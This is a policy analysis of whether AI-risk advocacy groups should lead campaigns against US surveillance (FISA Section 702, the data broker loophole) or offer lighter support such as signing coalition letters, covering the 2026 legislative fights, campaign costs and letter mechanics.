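# Sign-ons, grants and joint statements as alternatives to running campaigns against surveillance

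## Frontier-risk groups, surveillance and the lighter ways to help

A frontier-risk group is an organization whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI systems, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a system that people can no longer control. Opposition to government surveillance usually comes instead from rights organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which work mainly on civil liberties, civil rights or privacy. EFF has challenged secret surveillance powers for decades.

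In 2026 some organizations of both kinds signed the same letter. On March 19 more than 130 groups urged Congress not to renew a major surveillance law without first stopping government agencies from buying Americans' personal data. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026) lists the ACLU and EPIC among the signers, along with the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and The Alliance for Secure AI. The last three joined an effort that others led. A surveillance campaign, meaning a sustained attempt to change surveillance law or practice, needs its own staff, budget and strategy. Light support is help for a campaign that someone else runs, and a signature is the smallest form of it.

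### The groups

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is the clearest case of a frontier-risk group. It advocates, convenes and makes grants to steer powerful technology away from "extreme large-scale risks" (*Our mission*). Its platform already covers surveillance. *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls for a pause on frontier AI experiments and opposes extreme concentration of power, with governments that use AI for "Orwellian surveillance and control" as the first example.

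Encode AI, now usually just Encode, is a small advocacy team. Encode's *Our values and priorities* lists three priorities, which are preventing AI-enabled catastrophe, keeping children safe online and preventing extreme concentration of power. Encode counts as a frontier-risk group, though children's safety has little to do with frontier risk, because the victories it puts first are state laws on the safety practices of frontier AI companies, in California, New York and Illinois. Its ties to the rights organizations are older than its present work suggests. It grew out of Encode Justice, a student movement whose chapters EFF welcomed into its network of local allies, and it used to testify before state legislatures and city councils for limits on facial recognition.

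The Alliance for Secure AI is harder to classify, because it could as easily be called a general AI-policy group that takes catastrophic risk seriously as a frontier-risk group. Its *Our Priorities* starts with testing advanced models for catastrophic risks and keeping humans in control, then covers product liability, lost jobs, the energy use of data centers and export controls on chips. In March 2026, it launched a website that counts jobs lost to AI, according to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*.

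Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the most debatable of the four. Former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* gives equal weight to current harms, national security and emerging risks. The best evidence for counting ARI as a frontier-risk group is that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million for ARI under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. But this shows why the foundation funded ARI, which is weaker evidence than ARI's actual work. ARI is not listed among the signers of the March letter, though its absence from one letter is little evidence of its views.

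Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) already lists tools that threaten user privacy among its concerns, so a statement on data purchases would fit its existing agenda, though it would be a departure for a group that worked only on loss of control.

### Why AI changes surveillance

Surveillance used to take a lot of labor. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts that during the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many protections had depended on surveillance being this expensive. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) explains that before smartphones, tracking one person took a great deal of individual work, and nobody could go back and collect the person's past movements.

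A shortage of skill, as well as labour, limited surveillance. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) asks readers to imagine a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save such a person for its most important targets. A model that handles every dialect at once removes that shortage, leaving the cost of computing and storage as the limit.

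Software for combining databases existed long before large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Older tools mostly matched records that shared an identifier, such as a name or phone number. Language models can also read unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, and infer things that nobody wrote down. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks which people in a dataset hold "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to join a protest. Models are often overconfident, so the answers may be wrong, but a wrong answer can still put someone on a watchlist.

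The frontier-risk groups go on to argue that if analysis needs few people, a small group that controls a government can track its opponents without the cooperation of thousands of officials, and so stay in power more easily. This is why both the Future of Life Institute and Encode can list surveillance under concentration of power. The evidence that AI reduces the number of people needed for analysis is much better than the evidence that this would help a small group stay in power. Needing fewer analysts does not abolish courts or elections, and how far it would help a government get around them is a matter of judgement.

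Groups that fear AI-assisted attacks, however, have some reason to want good intelligence about the people who might attempt them. Grayer (2026) reports in *FISA* that national security officials credit foreign surveillance with stopping terrorist plots and ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure. These groups can consistently oppose mass surveillance of a country's own population, but not intelligence collection in general.

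### Section 702 and the data broker loophole

The American dispute is mainly about two legal questions, one concerning communications that the government compels companies to hand over and the other concerning data that it buys.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies oblige American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners they believe to be outside the United States. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves certifications once a year that set the scope of collection. The agencies choose targets within that scope, and no judge issues a warrant for each one. If a woman in Ohio emails a target, her email can end up in the government's database too, and an FBI agent may later search the database for her messages, also without a warrant.

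Critics call this last step a "backdoor search", because the agent would normally need a warrant to obtain the same email. The FBI made more than 7,000 searches for Americans' data in 2025, up 35 percent on the year before, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*. It also made 839 "sensitive" searches, a category that covers journalists, elected officials, political candidates and religious groups. Reformers want to require a warrant for searches about Americans, but most do not dispute that the government may spy on foreigners abroad.

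Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, collection continued because the law lets a certification run its course, and the current court orders last until March 17, 2027. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that in November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrived. Renewal was still unresolved at the start of December.

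The second question is about the data broker loophole, which lets the government buy personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The data come from ordinary phone apps. A weather or dating app may contain another company's tracking code, and an app that shows ads may send the phone's location and advertising identifier to dozens of firms that bid for the ad space. Brokers gather these records and sell them to customers that include government agencies.

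In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records, and in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the reasoning to much shorter periods. Agencies respond that both rulings apply to forcing a company to hand over data, not to buying it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology has compared this to police without a search warrant paying the landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key, and Resch repeats the analogy in *Surveillance for Sale*. The analogy is good if the phone's owner still has a claim on the data after an app has passed it along, which is the point in dispute. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would settle it by statute. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

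The two questions are legally separate, but they come up together because the government badly wants Section 702 renewed, which gives reformers a chance to attach conditions to the renewal bill.

Agencies can buy access to mobile phone location records through a product called Webloc. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes it as a constantly updated stream of records from up to 500 million mobile devices, going back up to three years. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a customer. The vendor, Penlink, sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a system for searching social media and the web that Penlink advertises as AI-powered. Citizen Lab does not establish that AI examines the purchased location records, and Penlink's advertising is weak evidence that it does.

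An experiment in Switzerland gives better evidence of what AI can do with such records. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, modelled on a real broker dataset. They gave the traces, without names, to a chain of AI agents built on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents inferred each person's home from where the phone was at night and their workplace from where it was during working hours. They turned the coordinates into addresses, checked a public register to see whether the home was a single house or a block of flats, and then searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who matched both places.

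The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers judged by hand that 25 of the 43 people were identifiable. On average, the work cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes per person. In a 2007 study, a researcher with simpler tools identified about 5 percent of 172 drivers.

At the Swiss price, running the agents on 100,000 phones would cost about $224,000. That matches the number of files the Army had in the Vietnam years, but the comparison makes the agents look somewhat more capable than they are. A name gives much less information than a file, the sample was small, the traces were simulated, and Switzerland has an unusually convenient register of buildings. Still, once the agents have attached a name to a trace, every other point in it shows where that person was and when, and the buyer has already paid for those points.

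### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Purchased data were also central to the dispute that brought surveillance to the attention of people who work on AI risk. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified systems under a contract that prohibited their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use". It threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply-chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act to force the change.

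Anthropic's chief executive refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he wrote that the law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Allowing "any lawful use" would therefore permit something close to what Anthropic wanted to forbid. According to a New York Times account cited by EPIC, the government had specifically asked for the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans.

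The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans, so no further restriction was necessary. Both sides could say they opposed mass domestic surveillance because the Pentagon does not count buying data as surveillance. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the administration canceled Anthropic's contracts and applied the supply-chain label, until then reserved for foreign companies, and that Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI has said its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), the terms do not explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data.

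Three weeks later the coalition wrote in its letter to Congress that the law "has not kept pace with the rapidly growing capabilities of AI". Amodei's statement contains almost the same sentence. The rights organizations had opposed data purchases for years, and the dispute gave them an argument about AI that frontier-risk groups could endorse without leaving their own subject. The argument applies much better to the data broker loophole than to Section 702, because Amodei expressly supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which Section 702 exists to provide.

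### Forms of light support and three tests

A group that accepts the argument still has to decide how much to do. The table lists the options roughly from least to most commitment.

| Form | What the group gives | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-on | Its name on a letter | The convener, who drafts the letter, recruits signers and delivers it |
| Joint statement | Its name on a shared text, often one of principles | The signers, or those who negotiate the wording |
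| Testimony | Staff expertise, in writing or at a hearing | The witness, on a subject that the committee chooses |
| Amicus brief | A "friend of the court" argument in a case between other parties | The group and anyone who files with it |
| Grant | Money for a rights organization | Mostly the recipient |
| Issue-specific alliance | Continuing work on one defined question | The allies together |

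The order is approximate. A grant may take less staff time than a brief, and a joint statement that requires hard negotiation may take more than either. The groups also have different resources. The Future of Life Institute has money to give, and has announced a program of up to $5 million for work on power concentration. Encode is one of the institute's grantees, but it has testified, run coalitions and filed an amicus brief over OpenAI's restructuring.

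Goodwill and mission drift are two of the three tests used to compare these forms of help. Goodwill is the readiness of rights organizations to trust, consult or help a frontier-risk group later. An invitation to help draft the next bill would be good evidence of it, unlike a friendly quotation in a press release. Mission drift occurs when a group's time, money or positions gradually move away from its stated purpose. One signature causes almost no drift, but a staff member spending half the year on FISA counts as drift unless the group can explain how that work relates to catastrophic risk.

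Partisan exposure is the risk that a group's action makes it look aligned with one party, so that it loses access to the other. Surveillance is an awkward issue in this respect because the parties have switched positions. In 2024 most Democrats in Congress supported renewing Section 702, and Donald Trump urged Republicans to kill it. By April 2026 Trump wanted it renewed without changes, and all but four House Democrats opposed that. Some Republicans held out for a warrant requirement throughout the spring, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that AI made it more important to close the data broker loophole. Encode, ARI and The Alliance for Secure AI all present themselves as working with both parties, so each could lose access to one of them.

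## What running a surveillance campaign takes

The fight over Section 702 shows how much work a campaign against surveillance involves. The law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The rights organizations wanted Congress to renew it only with two reforms: a warrant rule for searches about Americans and an end to the data broker loophole.

Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy organization, says it has led a coalition for these reforms under presidents of both parties. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote legal briefings, and EPIC and EFF were regular participants. Such a campaign needs people who can work on bill text with congressional staff, organize letters and polls, and track how each undecided member is likely to vote. The same people have to start again whenever Congress postpones its decision, which it did twice in 2026 before the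 law lapsed.

### Three reform bills

Campaigners who oppose a renewal need to offer members of Congress an alternative. By mid-March they could point to three bills that would each renew Section 702 with a warrant rule and limits on buying data.

The Security and Freedom Enhancement (SAFE) Act has the narrowest warrant rule. Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on February 23. According to *Lee, Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Protections Against Warrantless Data Searches* (2026), from Lee's office, the bill would renew the law for two years and still let an FBI agent search the database for an American's name. The agent would need a court order only to read the messages the search finds, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and cybersecurity. The bill also compromises on data brokers. If the government cannot pick out Americans' records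 before it buys a dataset, it may buy the whole set but must limit what it keeps and uses.

Rep. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, which would require the warrant earlier, before the search itself. It would also stop agencies from buying location and online activity records without legal authorization, according to his office's *Congressman Biggs Introduces Bill to End Warrantless Surveillance* (2026).

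The Government Surveillance Reform Act is much broader. *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, describes a four-year renewal with a warrant rule and a ban on buying Americans' data without a warrant. Federal law enforcement would also need a warrant for location data, web browsing, car data, and search and chatbot records. Fourteen organizations endorsed the bill, including the ACLU and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity.

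It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners wrote. EPIC (2026) says the broad bill includes key reforms that it and the coalition had called for. That is good evidence that the sponsors listened to them, but weaker evidence that EPIC's staff drafted any of the text.

Backing several bills helped the campaigners work with both parties. Demand Progress (2026) praised the Biggs bill in early March and the broader, bipartisan one a week later. But it also left reformers with three different texts to defend. Alex Marthews of Restore the Fourth, a group that opposes warrantless surveillance, asked the judiciary committees to combine their best parts before April.

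### From the first deadline to the lapse

Campaigners nearly won a House vote in 2024, when an amendment requiring a warrant failed 212 to 212. Two years later they had lost some of the amendment's supporters. Donald Trump asked for an 18-month "clean" renewal, meaning one without changes. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the amendment but now planned to support the law as it stood.

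Biggs tried to get a vote anyway. *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (U.S. House, 2026) would have replaced the whole text of the clean renewal with his own bill. House leaders then used a closed rule, which bars floor amendments, so members never voted on a warrant requirement. The only way left to press for reform was to defeat the renewal.

This worked in April. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that the director of the CIA briefed Republican members and the White House invited the holdouts over. After midnight on April 17, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to pass a five-year renewal with limited changes, but more than a dozen Republicans blocked it. He then tried the 18-month version, which about 20 Republicans and most Democrats voted down. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House passed only a ten-day extension, to April 30.

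On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191. The bill would have required lawyers to approve searches about Americans and a written justification for each search, and it would have set prison terms of up to five years for misuse. It had no warrant rule. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 42 Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans against.

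Campaigns count votes because of numbers like these. If 22 supporters had switched, the House would have tied at 213, and a bill fails on a tie, so the campaigners needed slightly more than half of those 42 Democrats. To find them in advance, someone has to know which members have made up their minds, which worry about looking weak on terrorism, and who might persuade them.

The bill failed in the Senate for an unrelated reason. Johnson had attached a ban on a central bank digital dollar to win over Republican holdouts, but the Senate's Republican leader had already ruled out such a ban. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead, and the House accepted it 261 to 111 on April 30 (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

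The campaigners now had a new deadline of June 12, and they again had to answer the argument that a lapse could disrupt intelligence gathering. Officials and industry leaders had given that warning before the first extension in April, when some phone carriers had also indicated that they might stop cooperating, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026).

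The Brennan Center replied with a short briefing, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). In it, the center said companies would have to keep cooperating for as long as the existing certifications lasted. The surveillance court had ordered Yahoo to comply during a similar lapse in 2008, and a company that refused now would risk fines of at least $250,000 a day. The briefing ends with the email addresses of two staff members. Even a briefing this short required a writer who knew the 2008 ruling well.

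By the start of June the Senate seemed close to a deal. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of its intelligence committee, had suggested a three-year extension, and Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat, was thought likely to support it. On June 2 Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator without intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had referred some of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats said they would let the law lapse over the appointment, as Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports.

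On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the renewal. Seven Republicans opposed it and one Democrat, John Fetterman, supported it. The House then rejected even a three-week extension, 218 to 198, with 19 Republicans voting against it, according to the newsletter writer Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The law lapsed on June 12.

Collection continued under the court's certifications, as the Brennan Center had said it would. The more important date for the agencies is March 17, 2027, when the existing orders expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, so they can hardly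 manage without a new law.

### The defense bill

In November, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed another way to renew Section 702, by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, before the new Congress arrived in January. Democrats had just won both chambers. Jim Himes, who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702", as Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

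The choice of bill matters because House and Senate negotiators write the final text of the defense bill together and each chamber then votes on the whole of it, so a member who wants a warrant rule would have to vote against the entire bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep Section 702 out. After spending the spring trying to defeat a bill of a few pages, the campaigners now had to keep a few pages out of a very large bill negotiated mostly in private.

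Campaigners have two bills to watch in early December, a short-term funding bill and the defense bill. Government funding runs out on December 11, and the defense bill is in trouble because of disputes over its cost and the war in Iran. *So much to do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reports that negotiators are considering combining the two. The attorney general and the heads of the intelligence agencies want Section 702 restored by December 9, but it is unclear whether either bill will restore it.

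Senior Democrats are divided. Banner and Backbone reports that Warner says the renewal can pass this year only if it is attached to a larger bill, while Durbin doubts that it can pass at all. Himes has said that Congress will act in the first quarter of 2027 if the attempt fails, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). The campaigners would then be starting again for at least the fourth time, though with a friendlier Congress.

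### How much credit the campaigners deserve

Two campaigners read the June 5 vote differently. Sean Vitka, the executive director of Demand Progress, said it showed that FISA had "no path forward" without a warrant rule. Elizabeth Goitein, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, called it "an interim victory" and said that some senators had changed their vote because of Pulte. Common Dreams (2026) quotes both. Goitein's account is more believable because she had good reason to credit her own side with the whole result and didn't, and because it matches the reporting on Warner.

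The vote count also supports her. With three more Democratic votes, the motion would have passed 50 to 49 instead of failing 47 to 52. The seven Republicans who opposed it could also have changed the result, since their votes would have brought it to 54. The campaign for a warrant can claim some credit only for the Republicans' opposition. Without the Pulte appointment, the Senate might well have passed a three-year renewal with no warrant rule. Sledge describes the collapse in Democratic support as temporary, and by November Warner and Himes were again pressing for renewal.

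The failure of the long renewals in April is better evidence that the campaign had an effect, because it came weeks before Pulte's appointment was known. Even then, it is unclear how many of the roughly 20 Republicans would have held out without lobbying. Some had wanted a warrant rule for years. Johnson evidently thought a ban on digital dollars would satisfy others, which suggests they had more than one complaint.

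The campaigners were right that collection would continue, and at least one senator made the same argument early on. On April 20, Sen. Dick Durbin told the Senate that there was "no emergency" because the certifications ran until 2027 (Office of Sen. Dick Durbin, 2026). He may have taken this from the campaigners or from the law, which is clear on the point. The director of national intelligence later testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

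Campaigners can also prepare to use events they do not cause. Within a week of the Pulte announcement, EFF had published an argument, carried in Techdirt's *702 reform*, that the appointment showed why the surveillance power needed limits. EFF added that it had wanted the same reforms when experienced people ran the agencies, which an organization that first took up the issue in June could not have said.

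Congress has passed neither the warrant rule nor the ban on data purchases that the campaign sought, and the surveillance continues. But the campaigners helped prevent a long renewal without reforms, which kept the question open until an election produced a Congress that may be more willing to listen. That is a real achievement, though it depended on a good deal of luck.

### Staff and money

Public filings can give only a rough idea of what such a campaign costs. Federal lobbying reports list an organization's total lobbying spending for the quarter and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each. Nonprofit tax returns have much the same limitation. An organization like EFF works on everything from free speech to patents, so its total spending gives little idea of how much went to Section 702.

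The campaign's spokespeople are a better starting point. Vitka and Hajar Hammado represented Demand Progress, Goitein and Hannah James were the Brennan Center's contacts, Jeramie Scott spoke for EPIC, and Matthew Guariglia wrote for EFF. Some of these six people surely had other work, but the count leaves out the organizers, press officers and lobbyists whom the public rarely sees. A reasonable guess is the equivalent of five to ten full-time people across the coalition.

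A single group that wanted to lead a campaign would need at least four staff: a lawyer who can draft bill text, a lobbyist with contacts in both parties, an organizer who looks after the coalition, and someone for research and the press. If each costs $175,000 a year with benefits and office space, the team costs $700,000. Polls, outside legal advice and travel might bring the total to $800,000. The polls are needed because when Vitka says that "clear majorities" of Americans oppose warrantless collection, a skeptical congressional office will want to see the numbers. The estimate could be off by 50% in either direction.

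A campaign over one full cycle, the two years from the 2024 renewal to the 2026 deadline, would cost about $1.6 million. That is more than half of the $3 million Open Philanthropy recommended for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which gives an idea of the scale of a frontier-risk group. Four people would probably be a large part of the staff at a group as small as Encode. The Future of Life Institute could afford the cost much more easily.

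A surveillance campaign also takes experience, which is harder to buy. Congress created Section 702 in 2008, and some members have tried to reform it for almost as long as it has existed. The leading rights organizations have worked through several renewals, and know which compromises failed before and which congressional staff to call.

Tax law also limits how much a charity can lobby. Demand Progress is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but cannot offer its donors a tax deduction. It has a sister charity that can offer the deduction but must keep its lobbying within the limit. Under the spending formula that charities can choose, one that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. Research and balanced analysis do not count toward the limit, but asking a senator to vote against a bill does. A charity of that size could run the $800,000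 campaign only if less than a third of the money went to lobbying.

### Whether a frontier-risk group should lead its own campaign

The best reason to lead a campaign is control over the message, since a group that joins the coalition also takes on demands that have little to do with AI. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) calls for a narrower definition of the companies that must assist the government and a stronger role for the outside experts who advise the surveillance court. Both may be good ideas, but a specialist in AI risk has no special knowledge of them.

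An AI group running its own campaign could focus on what AI does with purchased data, where the group might notice things that others miss. For example, the SAFE Act's compromise on data brokers lets the government buy a mixed dataset when it cannot identify Americans' records beforehand. With AI agents like those in the Swiss experiment, those records may be easy to identify a day after the purchase. The protection would then depend almost entirely on the rules for what data the government keeps and how it uses that data. Someone who understands the agents should explain this to the bill's sponsors.

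Leading a campaign also shows more commitment than signing a letter, which anyone can do in an afternoon. A group that spends two years and over a million dollars campaigning against surveillance obviously cares about the issue. Rights organizations would have reason to take such a group more seriously, provided its campaign helped theirs.

A new campaign might not help, because the coalition and its allies in Congress already make the argument about AI. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act with a warning that AI had outpaced privacy law, and the bill would already protect chatbot records. Marthews supports it partly because it would restrain the use of AI on the National Security Agency's databases. A new campaign would mostly repeat these arguments and compete for the attention of the same few undecided members.

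A newcomer's campaign could also do damage. If an AI group asked for human review whenever a model searches Section 702 data, congressional leaders looking for an easy concession could grant that, announce that they had dealt with AI, and drop the warrant rule. In June, Guariglia demanded a warrant requirement "or bust" in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026). A newcomer that settled for less, even with good intentions, would make this position much harder to hold. Experienced campaigners make such mistakes too, but they are more likely to ask their allies before accepting an offer.

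The same money could pay four capable policy staff to spend the two years on testing requirements for advanced models, where frontier-risk groups have much more expertise and fewer other organizations to rely on. Even an excellent surveillance campaign may succeed or fail because of a White House personnel announcement.

On Section 702, the case against leading a campaign is much stronger than the case for it. The existing coalition is experienced, AI is a secondary part of the dispute, and another leader would add little. The data broker loophole is a closer call because AI matters more there, but the same coalition already works on it. A separate campaign would make sense mainly if Congress closed the loophole without settling how agencies may use AI on data they already hold, and if no rights organization wanted to lead on that question. Even then, a group would need several years of funding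 and at least one person who had worked on a surveillance campaign before.

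## Signing coalition letters

A frontier-risk group that decides against running its own campaign can still sign letters from the coalition that runs one. Signing a letter takes perhaps five hours of staff time, or about $450 at the campaign-team salaries assumed above. At that cost, signing can be worthwhile even if it achieves little, but the group has very little control over how its signature is used.

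### From draft to delivery

The convener makes the most important decisions before most signers see anything. It picks the recipients, the request and the main argument, usually with the help of a few close allies. Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, convened the March 19 letter. A signer has no say at this stage, and spends no time on it, unless the convener asks for its advice.

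The convener then emails the draft to its contacts with a sign-up form and a deadline. Groups probably had up to ten days to sign the March 2026 letter, which Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) gives in full. In it, the coalition told congressional leaders that they would vote "in less than six weeks". The law had less than five weeks left when the letter went out, so the conveners probably wrote that sentence in the week of March 9.

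A signer spends most of its time reading the draft, checking it and getting the executive director's approval. Two or three hours should be enough if the group already has a position on the subject. If the board has to agree on one first, signing will take much longer and the group may miss the deadline.

Checking the facts in a coalition letter is hard. EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), the coalition letter of June 1, accuses the FBI of evading the search rules that Congress passed in 2024 by running searches through an "advanced filter function" and wrongly treating them as exempt. A specialist in AI risk can follow the links, but will mostly have to trust the lawyers at the ACLU and the Brennan Center, who also signed. That is reasonable, since those lawyers have worked on the law for years.

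A frontier-risk group is more useful for checking claims about AI. In a June 18 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), the signers cite research as evidence that AI can do in seconds what takes a human investigator hours. This may be right for some tasks, but the agents in the Swiss experiment needed 17 minutes per person. Writing "minutes" instead of "seconds" would have been safer and just as alarming.

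A signer can suggest edits, which might take another hour or two. Conveners can easily accept a factual correction, but they have good reason to refuse a change to the request, because every group that has already signed would have to approve the letter again. A signer therefore has the most influence early on, and when the convener particularly wants its name. The Future of Life Institute was probably in this position in March. Demand Progress listed it among the eight signers named at the top of its press release, and put "AI" first in the headline's list of the kinds of groups that had signed. Only about five of the 133 signers work mainly on AI, so the conveners needed those names to make the headline true.

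The convener also writes the press release, and signers may not see it beforehand. In March the signers asked Congress not to renew Section 702 "without first closing the data broker loophole". The release's headline said they were urging Congress to oppose renewal. The two positions were nearly equivalent that week because House leaders were offering a renewal without reforms, but a group that would gladly accept a reformed Section 702 might have preferred the wording it signed. The release also mentioned that the FBI director had admitted the day before that the bureau buys location data. This admission is not in the letter, presumably because the conveners could no longer change a text that 133 groups had approved.

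Small errors also occur at this stage. The March release lists a "Ministry University of Houston-Downtown", which joins the end of a church group's name to the name of a university. A signer should check its name in the published list, and can publish its own notice if it wants credit. The Consumer Federation of America's notice for the June 18 letter, *CFA Joins Letter Urging Congress to Include Warrant Requirement* (2026), consists of a one-sentence summary and a quotation, and could be written in half an hour.

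After publication, the convener's lobbyists take the letter to meetings with congressional staff. Signers don't have to attend, but a frontier-risk group can probably help most there, because staff may well ask how an AI system could identify people in a dataset without names, and few privacy lobbyists can answer in detail. Preparing for and attending a meeting takes about three hours. Groups can also submit letters for the official record of a hearing, as EPIC (2026) and several allies did when the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed Section 702 on January 28.

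Other groups can reuse a coalition letter's wording. In April more than a dozen Connecticut groups wrote to their state's members of Congress and repeated the March coalition's sentence about bulk collection almost word for word. Connecticut Public's *Local groups urge CT delegation to back surveillance law reforms* (2026) lists QuitGPT and a local chapter of Extinction Rebellion among the groups. The Connecticut groups singled out Rep. Jim Himes and added that the Trump administration "cannot be trusted with that power", which is blunter than anything in the March letter. The 133 original signers had no control over who reused their wording or what they added to it.

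By a rough estimate, a group that reads the letter and signs it spends about three hours, and one that negotiates edits and joins a meeting spends closer to ten. A charity should record this time as lobbying because the letters take a position on legislation, but a few hundred dollars of staff time will hardly affect its lobbying limit.

### Three letters on Section 702

The three letters below all concern the same law, and the coalitions sent them within about three months of each other.

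| Letter | Convener | Request | Signers | Frontier-risk signers | Political range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight | One reform: close the data broker loophole before any renewal | 133 | Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, The Alliance for Secure AI | Mostly progressive, with a few libertarian groups |
| June 1 | Not stated | Four reforms, including a warrant rule | 78 | The Alliance for Secure AI | Describes itself as bipartisan; mostly progressive, with a few libertarian and free-market groups |
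| June 18 | Not stated; Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) announced it | Two reforms: a warrant rule and an end to the data broker loophole | 14 on the House version | ARI | Civil rights, consumer and privacy groups, none of them clearly conservative |

Rocco's undated press release for ARI, *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, refers to 14 groups but names 15. ARI's letter had two versions, one for the House committees and one for the Senate's. The House version is dated June 18 and lists 14 groups, and the Consumer Federation of America announced the same day that it had joined. The fifteenth group in the release is the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which may have signed only the Senate version or joined after the House version was final. The release probably followed a few days later, since Rocco writes that the letters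 went out "late last week".

It is also unclear who convened the June 1 letter. EPIC (2026) says only that it "joined" the coalition. The letter cites Demand Progress's polls, which suggests that Demand Progress may have convened it. But the Center for Democracy and Technology is about as likely, because a similar coalition letter in April, posted by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), gives the email address of the Center's Jake Laperruque. A group that receives such a draft should ask who is running the letter, if only to know who will answer questions about it.

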